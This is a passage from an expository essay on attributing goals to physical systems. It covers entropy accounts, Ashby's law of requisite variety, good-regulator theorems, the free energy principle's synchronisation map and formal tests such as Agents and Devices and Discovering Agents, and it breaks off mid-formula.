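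The sheet of paper, if the observer tracks it alone, rises in entropy from 0 bits when blank to 3 bits after printing. The same thing happened to the robot's memory. In Samengo's account the record is a by-product of reaching the goal, whereas for an archivist it is the goal.

In the discussion of her essay, Samengo excluded one-to-one mappings, arguing that their outputs are just their inputs under new names. This describes translation poorly, since the translator's task is to supply the new names. She gave a better reason in her exchange with Natesh, where she argued that a system with a goal tends to reach it despite interference, and that the possible obstacles are among the inputs. Suppose the photocopier works equally well under four levels of room light. There are then 32 combinations of original and light (5 bits) but only eight possible copies (3 bits). The mapping from original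 and light to copy is many-to-one, even though the mapping from original to copy is one-to-one.

Under this answer, the claim still holds for any copier or translator that can overcome some kind of interference, but the observer has to decide which differences are interference. Someone using the copies to measure the light in the room, for example, would want them to vary with the light and not with the originals.

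Shuffling cards is harder to accommodate because the dealer's aim is disorder. A new pack comes in a known order, so its entropy is 0 bits. After a thorough shuffle, all the orders are about equally likely, and the entropy is

$$\log_2(52!) \approx 226 \text{ bits.}$$

A dealer who shuffles cards has a goal, although Samengo said that random components don't fit the idea of a goal. A one-to-one mapping wouldn't serve the dealer's purpose. In a perfect riffle, the dealer splits the pack exactly in half and interleaves the cards one by one. If the top card stays on top each time, eight perfect riffles return the pack to its original order. The dealer needs small, unpredictable variations in each riffle, and these bring information into the pack from outside, whereas in Samengo's examples information leaves the system.

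"Well mixed" describes what the players know about a pack of cards. No particular order is well mixed in itself, since a fair shuffle is as likely to produce the factory order as any other. A defender could say that the dealer's shuffle is many-to-one because it takes packs in many different orders, some sorted and some half-sorted, and makes them all well mixed. But for a cheat who has secretly seen every card, the shuffled pack has an entropy of 0 bits, so the shuffle has failed.

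### Tracking the error instead

The observer can also save the claim about the copier by choosing a different variable. Call the originals pages 1 to 8 and the blank sheet page 0. If $x$ is the number of the original and $y$ is the number on the sheet, the error is

$$e = y - x .$$

Before copying, $y = 0$ and the error is equally likely to be any whole number from −1 to −8, so its entropy is 3 bits. After copying, the error is always 0. The mapping from initial to final error is therefore many-to-one, although the mapping from original to copy is one-to-one. If a broken machine always prints page 1, the mapping from original to copy is many-to-one and the entropy of the printed pages is 0 bits, but the error can still take eight values.

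The error distinguishes a working copier from a broken one, which the printed page alone cannot do. But the observer has to know what the copier is for to define the error. Entropy cannot provide this information, because its formula applies equally well to the error and the printed page.

If the observer can choose any target, this method also attributes goals to things that don't seem to have any. A puck that slides without friction at $v$ metres per second will be $10v$ metres away after ten seconds, and an observer could call that distance its target. If eight speeds are equally likely, the error starts at $-10v$, which can take eight different values, and always ends at 0. The puck then appears as successful as the copier, because the observer took the target from the outcome.

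Some of these cases respond differently to interference. If somebody slows the puck after five seconds, it will fall short of $10v$ and nothing will correct the error. A copier that scanned its own pages and reprinted any with smudges would bring the error back to zero. An ordinary copier wouldn't, but the person using it might notice the smudge and press the button again. In that case, it makes more sense to attribute the goal to the person, or to the person and machine together.

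If we use the error, we concede that attributing a goal depends on the choice of variable, and Samengo would welcome this. But an observer who has chosen a target can still be wrong about whether the system will correct a disturbance.

### Why choosing can raise entropy

The physicist Carlo Rovelli also bases agency on what a description leaves out, but he associates it with a rise in entropy. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) treats an agent as a system whose own physical causes somebody has ignored. A gas heats up when it is compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving the air down a mountainside. To somebody who studies only the gas, the person and the wind are both agents. Likewise, a meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent to somebody who studies the Moon's surface. Rovelli calls a person deciding whether to open a door an *independent agent*, because the processes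 inside the person are too complex for anyone to reconstruct.

Rovelli then asks where the information in a choice comes from. A dog might bury its bone in any of eight flowerbeds. If nothing in the large-scale state of the world settles which, somebody who sees the dog choose one gains $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Rovelli assumes that this information must come from somewhere, and argues that a rise in entropy has to pay for it. With $N$ alternatives and entropy measured in bits, he requires

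$$\log_2 N < \Delta S ,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the increase in entropy.

His model of a choice needs only a hot object and some cold ones. For example, a hot poker occasionally touches one of eight cold bricks at random. The bricks all start with about the same energy, but the one it touches then stays warmer for a while. The contact has picked out one of eight alternatives, and the flow of heat from the poker to the brick has raised the total entropy. If the poker were no hotter than the bricks, no net heat would flow from it to warm one of them. Even for a choice between two bricks, the poker's excess thermal energy has to be much larger than the average thermal energy of a single degree of freedom in the bricks (one independent way in which their particles can move).

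Rovelli's and Samengo's accounts are compatible because they describe different variables. Samengo's describes a many-to-one mapping from the starting states of a chosen subsystem to its end states. In Rovelli's, one large-scale past of the agent and its surroundings together can lead to many large-scale futures. The dog's choice opens up eight possible futures, and at the same time a bone that could have been anywhere in the garden ends up in one of only eight places. The dog's muscles produce far more entropy, as heat, than the bone's position loses. Rovelli remarks that a choice appears to lower entropy only to somebody who ignores the agent's physics, which is close to Samengo's conclusion about goals.

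However, Rovelli's account of agency is not an account of goals. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) class it as a weak account and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's as a strong one, and offer their own as a middle position. Rovelli's account is weak in that the poker can "choose" a brick without any tendency to reach that brick if something gets in the way. Conversely, a chess computer pursues checkmate against many different defences, but if its rules fully determine each move, Rovelli holds that the choice itself produces no entropy.

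## One-to-one responses in systems that regulate

A chess computer usually has to play different moves to reach checkmate against different defences. Samengo's entropy argument compares only the start of a process with its end, so it leaves out this middle step, in which the system brings different situations to the same end by responding to them differently.

Gerd Sommerhoff described this step in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and called it *directive correlation*. A system's responses are directively correlated with its circumstances if both depend on the same earlier events and vary together so that their combination always meets some condition. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates Sommerhoff's approach with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture all vary, and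 the hunter regulates well if the shot hits the bird despite these variations.

Suppose the shot takes a tenth of a second to arrive. A bird flying at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time, and one flying at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres, so the hunter has to aim that far ahead. The mapping from the bird's speed to the hunter's aim is one-to-one, but the mapping from speed to result is many-to-one, because the shot hits both birds. A hunter who always aimed 1.5 metres ahead would hit only the slower bird.

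In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby tentatively matches Sommerhoff's terms with his own. He treats the earlier event as a disturbance, and the circumstances as a table listing the outcome of every combination of disturbance and response. He can work out from such a table how many different responses a regulator needs.

### The law of requisite variety

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and points to 0. A disturbance turns it $d$ steps clockwise, where $d$ is a whole number from 0 to 7. A regulator that knows $d$ then turns it $r$ more steps. Eight steps bring the dial back to where it was, so

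$$\text{outcome} = (d + r) \bmod 8 ,$$

where "mod 8" means the remainder after dividing by 8.

Ashby's argument requires only that, under any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. The dial meets this condition. If the regulator always turns the dial three steps, for example, the eight disturbances lead to eight different positions.

Under this condition, each response can bring at most one disturbance to any particular outcome. A regulator with four responses can therefore bring at most four disturbances to the same outcome, and eight disturbances will produce at least two outcomes. In general, if there are $n_D$ disturbances and $n_R$ responses, the number of outcomes $n_O$ is at least $n_D / n_R$. Taking logarithms gives Ashby's *law of requisite variety*,

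$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R ,$$

where $V$ is the variety, in bits, of the outcomes, disturbances and responses.

| Disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, with all eight available | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response, with only 0, 2, 4 and 6 available | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

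With eight matched responses, the dial always ends at 0. With four, the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below two. The law sets a minimum, but a regulator can't always reach it. If the four available responses were 0, 1, 2 and 4, for instance, even the best regulator would produce three outcomes.

The first regulator's responses have to be one-to-one. If it gave two disturbances the same response, the dial would end in a different position for each. Whenever Ashby's condition holds, a regulator can therefore hold the outcome constant only if its mapping from disturbances to responses is one-to-one.

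This strict requirement applies only if a single outcome is acceptable. If positions 0 and 1 are both acceptable, four responses are enough, with each used for two disturbances. How finely a regulator must distinguish disturbances therefore depends partly on how finely the observer distinguishes outcomes.

An ordinary thermostat can only switch the heat on or off, but if it can switch once a minute, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of responses in ten minutes. Ashby makes a similar point about a water bath exposed to draughts, sunshine and cold objects. If these disturbances follow no pattern, 400 of them can form $3^{400}$ different sequences, and perfect regulation requires at least as many sequences of responses.

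A thermostat also differs from the dial's regulator in that it responds only after the temperature has changed, so the temperature always shows some trace of the disturbance. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and contrast it with regulation that responds directly to the cause of the change. In their example of the second kind, a cow's nervous system senses a stream of ice-cold air at the skin, and the temperature in her brain rises without falling first. This kind of regulation can in principle be perfect, whereas error-controlled regulation can keep the outcome only approximately constant.

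Having many responses is no use if they don't match the disturbances. The entropy version of the law makes this clear with *mutual information*, $I(D;R)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance. If $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains, then under Ashby's condition

$$H(D) - I(D;R) = H(D \mid R) \le H(O \mid R) \le H(O) .$$

The first inequality holds because, once the response is fixed, the outcomes are at least as varied as the disturbances. The second holds because learning the response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. If the disturbances are equally likely and a regulator turns the dial by a random amount, its eight possible responses have no mutual information with the disturbance, so the outcome keeps all 3 bits of uncertainty. If the regulator matches its response to each disturbance, the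 responses carry 3 bits of information about the disturbance, and the outcome's entropy can fall to 0.

A good regulator therefore keeps information about disturbances out of the outcome. In Ashby's example, passengers in a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty.

### Why a marble needs no response

The law follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, but an experiment can show whether a particular system meets its condition. A marble in a bowl does not, because different disturbances lead to the same outcome under a fixed response. If somebody pushes the marble to any of eight places inside the rim, it returns to the bottom each time, even though nothing selects a response, so no second response is needed.

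Ashby extends the law to such cases. Suppose that under each fixed response, every outcome that occurs results from $k$ different disturbances. Then

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R - \log_2 k .$$

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, calls this extra reduction *buffering*. For the marble, $V_D$ is 3 bits, $V_R$ is 0 and $k$ is 8, so the minimum is $3 - 0 - 3 = 0$ bits. Ashby's example of a passive defence is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of bite and blow to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. He contrasts it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to meet each attack with the right parry. If both defences succeed, the tortoise's tissues and the fencer's blood volume stay within normal limits, but only the fencer has to watch the opponent.

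This contrast suggests attributing goals to a system only when its many-to-one outcome comes from a response that distinguishes between disturbances. This stricter criterion excludes the marble, the pendulum and the rolling stone, which also have many-to-one outcomes, but still includes the thermostat and the homing missile. It also suggests an experiment in which somebody fixes a water bath's heater at one setting and exposes the bath to the same draughts and cold objects as before. The bath's temperature will vary over a wider range, and the increase shows how much the heater's varying response contributed.

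The criterion still depends on what the observer counts as a response. The force that returns the marble to the bottom is different for each displacement. If an observer calls this force the response, the marble meets the condition, because under any fixed force, marbles that start in different places end up in different places. To exclude the marble, the observer has to treat the force as part of the circumstances, which is the same kind of choice that Nagel's independence requirement needed. As with the governor, an observer can disconnect a heater and leave the bath intact, but can't disconnect the restoring force from the bowl. Ashby accepts that observers have to draw a line between the disturbances and the rest of the system, but can often draw it in several equally satisfactory ways.

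Even with the boundary fixed, the criterion admits things that don't seem to have goals. A spring hanging from a hook stretches by a different amount for each weight and settles where its pull equals the weight. The mapping from weight to stretch is one-to-one, and the mapping from weight to final net force is many-to-one, because the final net force is always zero. If the spring stayed at one length, different weights would leave different net forces. So the spring meets the criterion, but few people would say it is trying to balance the weight.

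*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* requires a process to reach the same result in varied circumstances and also to fit with the rest of the system's dynamics, with different parts working together. The second requirement might exclude the spring. Sweating fits with the rest of an animal's regulation, whereas a lone spring has no other parts to work with. But a spring inside a clock does work with other parts, so an observer still has to decide what kind of coordination counts.

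The criterion can also be too strict if "distinguishes between disturbances" means giving each one its own response. A tortoise pulls in its head whether the threat is a dog, a fox or a falling branch. It has to distinguish danger from safety, but its shell makes finer distinctions unnecessary. A more reasonable version requires responses to differ only where the same response would lead to an unacceptable outcome.

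### What sensing can add

A theorem about control separates the contribution of the shell from that of the fencer's eyes. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare an *open-loop* controller, which acts without observing the system, with a *closed-loop* controller, which measures the system first. If $X$ is the system's state and $C$ is the controller's, then the fall in entropy that closed-loop control can produce satisfies

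$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C) .$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy that open-loop control can produce. Each bit of information from sensing can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one extra bit.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a two-state system, such as a switch that is either up or down. The controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. Each action is a one-to-one mapping, so a controller that cannot measure the switch's state cannot reduce the switch's entropy. If up and down are equally likely, they are still equally likely after a flip. But a controller that can measure the state can flip the switch when it is up and leave it alone when it is down. The switch then always ends down, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

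A sensor that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time helps less, because it supplies only 0.531 bits of information. The controller then leaves the switch up in 10% of cases, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. The entropy has fallen by 0.531 bits, the most the theorem allows.

The theorem also explains why a marble doesn't need a sensor. If the controller had a third action that pushed the switch down whatever its position, that action would merge the two states and remove all the uncertainty without any sensing. A bowl with friction removes uncertainty about the marble's position in the same way. Sensing is essential only when no available action merges states by itself.

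$\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ needs careful interpretation. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups, and a controller has two possible actions.

| Ball starts in cup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where action A leaves it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Where action B leaves it | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Without a sensor, either action reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A sensor that reports only whether the ball is in the first two cups or the last two provides 1 bit of information. If the controller uses A in the first case and B in the second, the ball always ends in cup 1, so the entropy falls by 2 bits. This equals the theorem's limit, which is the sensor's 1 bit plus $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the maximum over every possible distribution of starting states, not just the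 actual one. Here it is 1 bit, because action A removes 1 bit when the ball is known to be in one of the first two cups. The actual distribution alone would give a limit of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits, which this controller exceeds.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out that the bound applies to a single action, although physicists have found similar results for repeated actions. Goals also usually concern the size of an error, not just its uncertainty. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a more general class of costs.

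A controller sometimes needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If every available action at least doubles the range of possible positions at each step, the position's entropy rises by at least 1 bit per step when the controller senses nothing. Touchette and Lloyd's result implies that the controller needs at least 1 bit of information at every step to keep the entropy from rising.

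Touchette and Lloyd regard the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. A controller with crossed wires would always leave the switch up instead of down. Like the copier that always prints page 1, it would reduce the entropy to 0 bits and still fail, even though it gathered and used as much information as a working controller.

### Does a good regulator contain a model?

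Conant and Ashby call a regulator *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, given how often each state of the regulated system occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one response $h(s)$ for each state $s$ of that system.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in a way that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome 2. Shifting the balance slightly towards at least one of these responses would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy. All the responses it uses in that state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one without doing any worse. Repeating this for every state gives the function $h$.

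This result is weaker than the one stated in the title. A regulator with two identical heating elements could choose between them at random each time and still be optimal, although its responses would not be a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. Their idea of a model is also weak. The dial's regulator has a one-to-one $h$, so somebody can work out the disturbance from its response. But if a bath is so well insulated that its temperature never changes, $h$ can send every state to "do nothing". That is still a function, though nobody can learn anything about the bath from the response.

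*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem with a different idea of a model. An observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as new information arrives. The theorem applies whether the system regulates its surroundings or its own internal state, as an animal does with its body temperature.

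In a simple example, a room gets one degree warmer each minute its heater is on and one degree cooler each minute it is off. After each change, a thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on at 19°C or below, off at 21°C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. An observer who wants the room to stay between 19°C and 21°C specifies a *good set*, which contains every combination of heater state and temperature in that range.

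Some combinations in the good set lead out of it. If the heater is off at 19°C, the next temperature will be 18°C, and if it is on at 21°C, the next will be 22°C. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. Here it consists of four combinations that the system cycles through in order: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C. Virgo and colleagues call a system a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

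| Heater | Temperatures in the good set | Temperatures in the regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 |
| Off | 19, 20 or 21 | 20 or 21 |

The second column is the *normative map*, which lists the temperatures that satisfy the attributed goal in each state. The third is the *belief map*, which lists the temperatures that, in the observer's interpretation, the system considers possible. While the heater is on, the observer interprets the system as believing that the room is at 19°C or 20°C.

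These beliefs change as a reasonable person's might. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the room was at 19°C or 20°C would expect 20°C or 21°C next. If the thermometer then showed 21°C, the heater would switch off, and the belief would become "20°C or 21°C", which is correct. If it showed 20°C, the heater would stay on, and the belief would remain "19°C or 20°C". This is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information as long as its belief doesn't rule out the truth.

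The proof shows that each condition for regulation is equivalent to a condition for consistent beliefs. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when its beliefs always update consistently. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when at least one of the system's states has a belief that could be true. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when every temperature the system "believes" possible satisfies its goal. With this choice of maps, a system is therefore a good regulator if and only if the beliefs the observer attributes to it always imply that its goal is met.

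The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer attributes only one, unchanging belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. An observer who treated a bowl as the regulator and the marble as its environment would also attribute a single unchanging belief to the bowl. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue and witness. A thermostat is somewhere in between, but Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

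Even if the interpretation is not trivial, the observer must choose which part of the world to treat as the agent. The definitions are nearly symmetrical, so the observer could equally call the room the regulator and the thermostat its environment. The observer must also choose the good set, which specifies what the agent is trying to do. If the good set contains every possible combination, any system counts as a good regulator.

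Third, the observer chooses how to interpret the agent as achieving its goal by choosing a regulating set. Suppose the observer widens the acceptable range to 18–22°C. The original cycle is still a regulating set, but there is now a larger one, in which the heater can be on at any temperature from 18°C to 21°C and off at any from 19°C to 22°C. An observer who chooses the larger set attributes a vaguer belief to the same thermostat.

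Virgo and colleagues accept that different observers may attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system, but agree with Dennett that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Once someone has fixed the boundary and the good set, the system's dynamics determine whether a regulating set exists. They also suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as studying every possible division and goal, scoring the alternatives, or requiring the good set to contain exactly the states in which the system still exists. The last option would fit the self-maintenance view of goals. But the theorem takes the good set as given, so it cannot show that a system has one goal and not another.

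### The map in the free energy principle

The *free energy principle*, a theory of self-organisation that originated in neuroscience, also connects a system's internal states with its environment. It divides the world into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket* between them. Someone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the external state from the internal state. For an animal, the blanket would include the states of its senses and its actions on its surroundings.

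For each blanket state $b$, there is an expected internal state $\mu(b)$ and an expected external state $\eta(b)$. The principle links them with a *synchronisation map* $\sigma$ such that

$$\sigma(\mu(b)) = \eta(b) .$$

If this map exists, an observer who knows the expected internal state can work out the expected external state. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes it as a link between internal states and their most likely external causes.

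*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) holds that a smooth map of this kind is assured because each blanket state has a unique pair of most likely internal and external states. But this uniqueness does not guarantee a map. Suppose the blanket has two variables, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the most likely internal and external states are $\mu = b_1 + b_2$ and $\eta = b_1 - b_2$. Each blanket state then has a unique pair, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give $\mu = 1$, while $\eta$ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so no function can map $\mu$ to $\eta$.

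The map exists if $\mu$ is one-to-one, because each expected internal state then identifies a single blanket state, which determines the expected external state. But the map requires only that any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. If $\eta$ were $2(b_1 + b_2)$, for example, the map would double the internal state, even though many blanket states would still share the same $\mu$. Similarly, a regulator can give two disturbances the same response only if they don't need different ones.

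Later work on the principle treats the map more cautiously. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) describes the map's existence as an assumption of the principle. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) constructs the map by working backwards through $\mu$, and accepts that if the necessary condition fails, internal states do not fully represent external ones. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) similarly explains that one can always define such a map, but that it gives the correct expected external state only under certain conditions. The last two works illustrate this using a million samples from a simulated system with one internal, one blanket and one external variable, and include a case where the map fails. In such a system, $\mu$ and $\eta$ are linear. The map can therefore fail only if the expected internal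 state is the same for every blanket state while the expected external state varies, which makes the internal state as uninformative as the doorstop's.

Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to remove some of the approximations and technical assumptions behind the 2019 version of the principle. They see a similarity between the synchronisation map and their belief map but do not know whether the two are precisely related. Their theorem needs no one-to-one condition because a belief can be a set of possibilities instead of a single best estimate. In the example where $\mu = 1$ for both blanket states, an observer could attribute to the system the belief that the external state is either 1 or −1.

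## Proofs and scores for reading behaviour as goal-directed

The regulator theorem takes the acceptable outcomes as given, so it applies only after an observer has proposed a goal. Other researchers start from a record of what a system does and try to work out whether it has a goal. Some score how goal-directed the behaviour is, and others prove how much any record of behaviour could establish.

### Device or agent

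*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two competing kinds of description. A *device* description states the system's input-output mapping directly. An *agent* description states a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever best achieves it. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" describes the program's play briefly. A device description suits a falling stone better, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

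To compare the descriptions, an observer calculates how probable each makes the system's actions. Let $P_A$ be the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent and $P_D$ their probability if it is a device. If the observer begins with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{P_A}{P_A + P_D} .$$

Each probability is an average over a list of candidates. Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves one square at a time around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move based on the direction of the last move and the kind of square in front. These have 24 combinations, which gives $4^{24}$ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. The list of agents has only four goals, one for each balloon, though an agent may have any error rate.

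The device description's predictions improve with repetition. When the triangle first meets a combination, each direction has a probability of 1/4. If it has gone the same way all $n$ times it has met that combination, the probability that it will do so again is $(n+1)/(n+4)$, which is 0.4 after one occasion and 0.7 after six. The agent description computes the shortest routes to a balloon and assigns most of the probability to steps along them.

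The results below are negative log likelihoods, $-\ln P$, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Along the walls, turning at each one | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

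For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference is $18.16 - 11.31 = 6.85$, so the path is $e^{6.85} \approx 944$ times as probable under the agent description. If an observer starts with even odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 99.9%, but it is only about 49% if the observer starts out thinking that one triangle in a thousand is an agent.

The random path shows a limit of comparing only two descriptions. The comparison gives the device description a probability of 92%, although guessing each direction with probability 1/4 would have scored $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$, better than either description.

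The probability of an agent also depends on how many candidate goals the observer lists. Each of the four balloons gets a quarter of the agents' prior probability. If the observer listed 100 equally likely goals instead, and only the magenta balloon explained the path, that balloon's share would fall to a hundredth. The evidence for an agent would be 25 times weaker, and the probability of an agent would drop from 99.9% to 97.4%.

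Leaving something off the list can distort the result more. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Lower scores are better, and if agents cannot switch goals, the agent description scores 92.14 and the device description 64.49, which makes the device description about a trillion times better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description of the same path scored 30.30, making it better than the device description by an even larger factor.

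An observer who considers every possible device and every possible goal, giving shorter descriptions more weight, still faces these choices. A device description could contain a general planning program together with a goal, so an agent description could never be shorter by more than the fixed length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for the time they take to compute, but this scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description, though the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large that penalty should be.

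### Goals that fit any behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop the list of candidates and ask which systems could be pursuing some goal. They give the observer complete knowledge of how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, rather than just one path. The observer then invents an environment, which needn't resemble the real one. This environment determines what the system senses after each action and when an event called *success* occurs. If the system's behaviour makes at least one success as likely as possible there, the observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

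Every system allows at least one such interpretation, because we can choose a goal for which success is equally likely whatever the system does. Any behaviour is then optimal, as with the zero reward function. A stricter requirement is that a goal and a set of beliefs make the system's behaviour the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the system is *deterministic*, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

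A toy car at a fork shows why random behaviour fails. Suppose it turns left with a probability of 0.7 and right with a probability of 0.3. If turning left leads to success with probability $L$ and turning right with probability $R$, the toy succeeds with probability

$$0.7L + 0.3R .$$

The toy's behaviour is never the only optimal one. If $L$ and $R$ differ, always taking the better turn beats it. If they are equal, always turning left does just as well.

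For a deterministic system, an observer can always invent an environment in which only the system's actual behaviour is optimal. For example, each step that matches this behaviour could give a one-in-two chance of success, while a single wrong step removed all further chances. A system that first went wrong on its fourth step would succeed with probability 7/8, but one that never went wrong would be certain to succeed eventually. This works even for a stone that never moves. An observer can say that the stone believes any movement would ruin its chances, which is close to what Dennett said about the lectern.

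The result changes if the observer compares only systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues use the absent-minded driver problem from game theory. In a simple version, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. She leaves too early if she always turns off and misses both exits if she never does. If she turns off with probability $p$ at each exit, she succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 1/2$. Random behaviour is therefore uniquely best among drivers without a memory.

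Knowing everything a system would do isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its goal. In an example from *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a system goes to place X if its first step succeeds and to place Y if it fails, but it cannot tell the two places apart. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y. If the system wants at least one success, it should always choose B, even if it reaches X 90% of the time, because in X it has already succeeded. One observer might say that the system acts as if it were sure of being in Y, another that it knows it is probably in X but cares only about succeeding at least once, and both descriptions would fit everything it does.

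McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. The triangle's scores compare how well two lists of descriptions predict a path, not whether any goal fits it, so their theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong. But it means that a test of behaviour can rule something out only if the observer first restricts the goals and beliefs that may be attributed. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that it has no way to rank the attributions it permits, and suggests that limits on memory and computation might help provide one.

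### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything designed for the job. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a method like the one used on the triangle could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let water past.

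In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ice makes it slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7 ,$$

compared with 0.3 for choosing left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that switches after enough trials passes the test. It needs those trials, because an animal that doesn't know about the change has no reason to act differently.

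The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values a particular square only as a means to the cheese, by making the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, reaching the square was only a means. If it still adjusts, it seems to care about the square itself.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error usually stops adapting once its training ends, so the training process passes the test but the finished program generally does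 not. An insect with fixed reflexes would presumably also fail unless the observer included the natural selection that shaped it. The result therefore depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary in time as well as in space.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. The method detects the mouse's decision only if the model includes the cheese, or something through which the mouse's movements affect the cheese. The experimenter must be able to change how these variables behave in ways that alter the best choice, and the mouse must be able to respond. Even then, the method can identify decisions where there are none. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer under stronger assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally after every change. Real mice don't always do this, so the proof gives less assurance about real mice than about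 idealised ones.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. This number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

A goal alone doesn't predict how well the system will pursue it. For each level of success, they therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. If $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ its choice and $U$ the value of the outcome, this behaviour has the form

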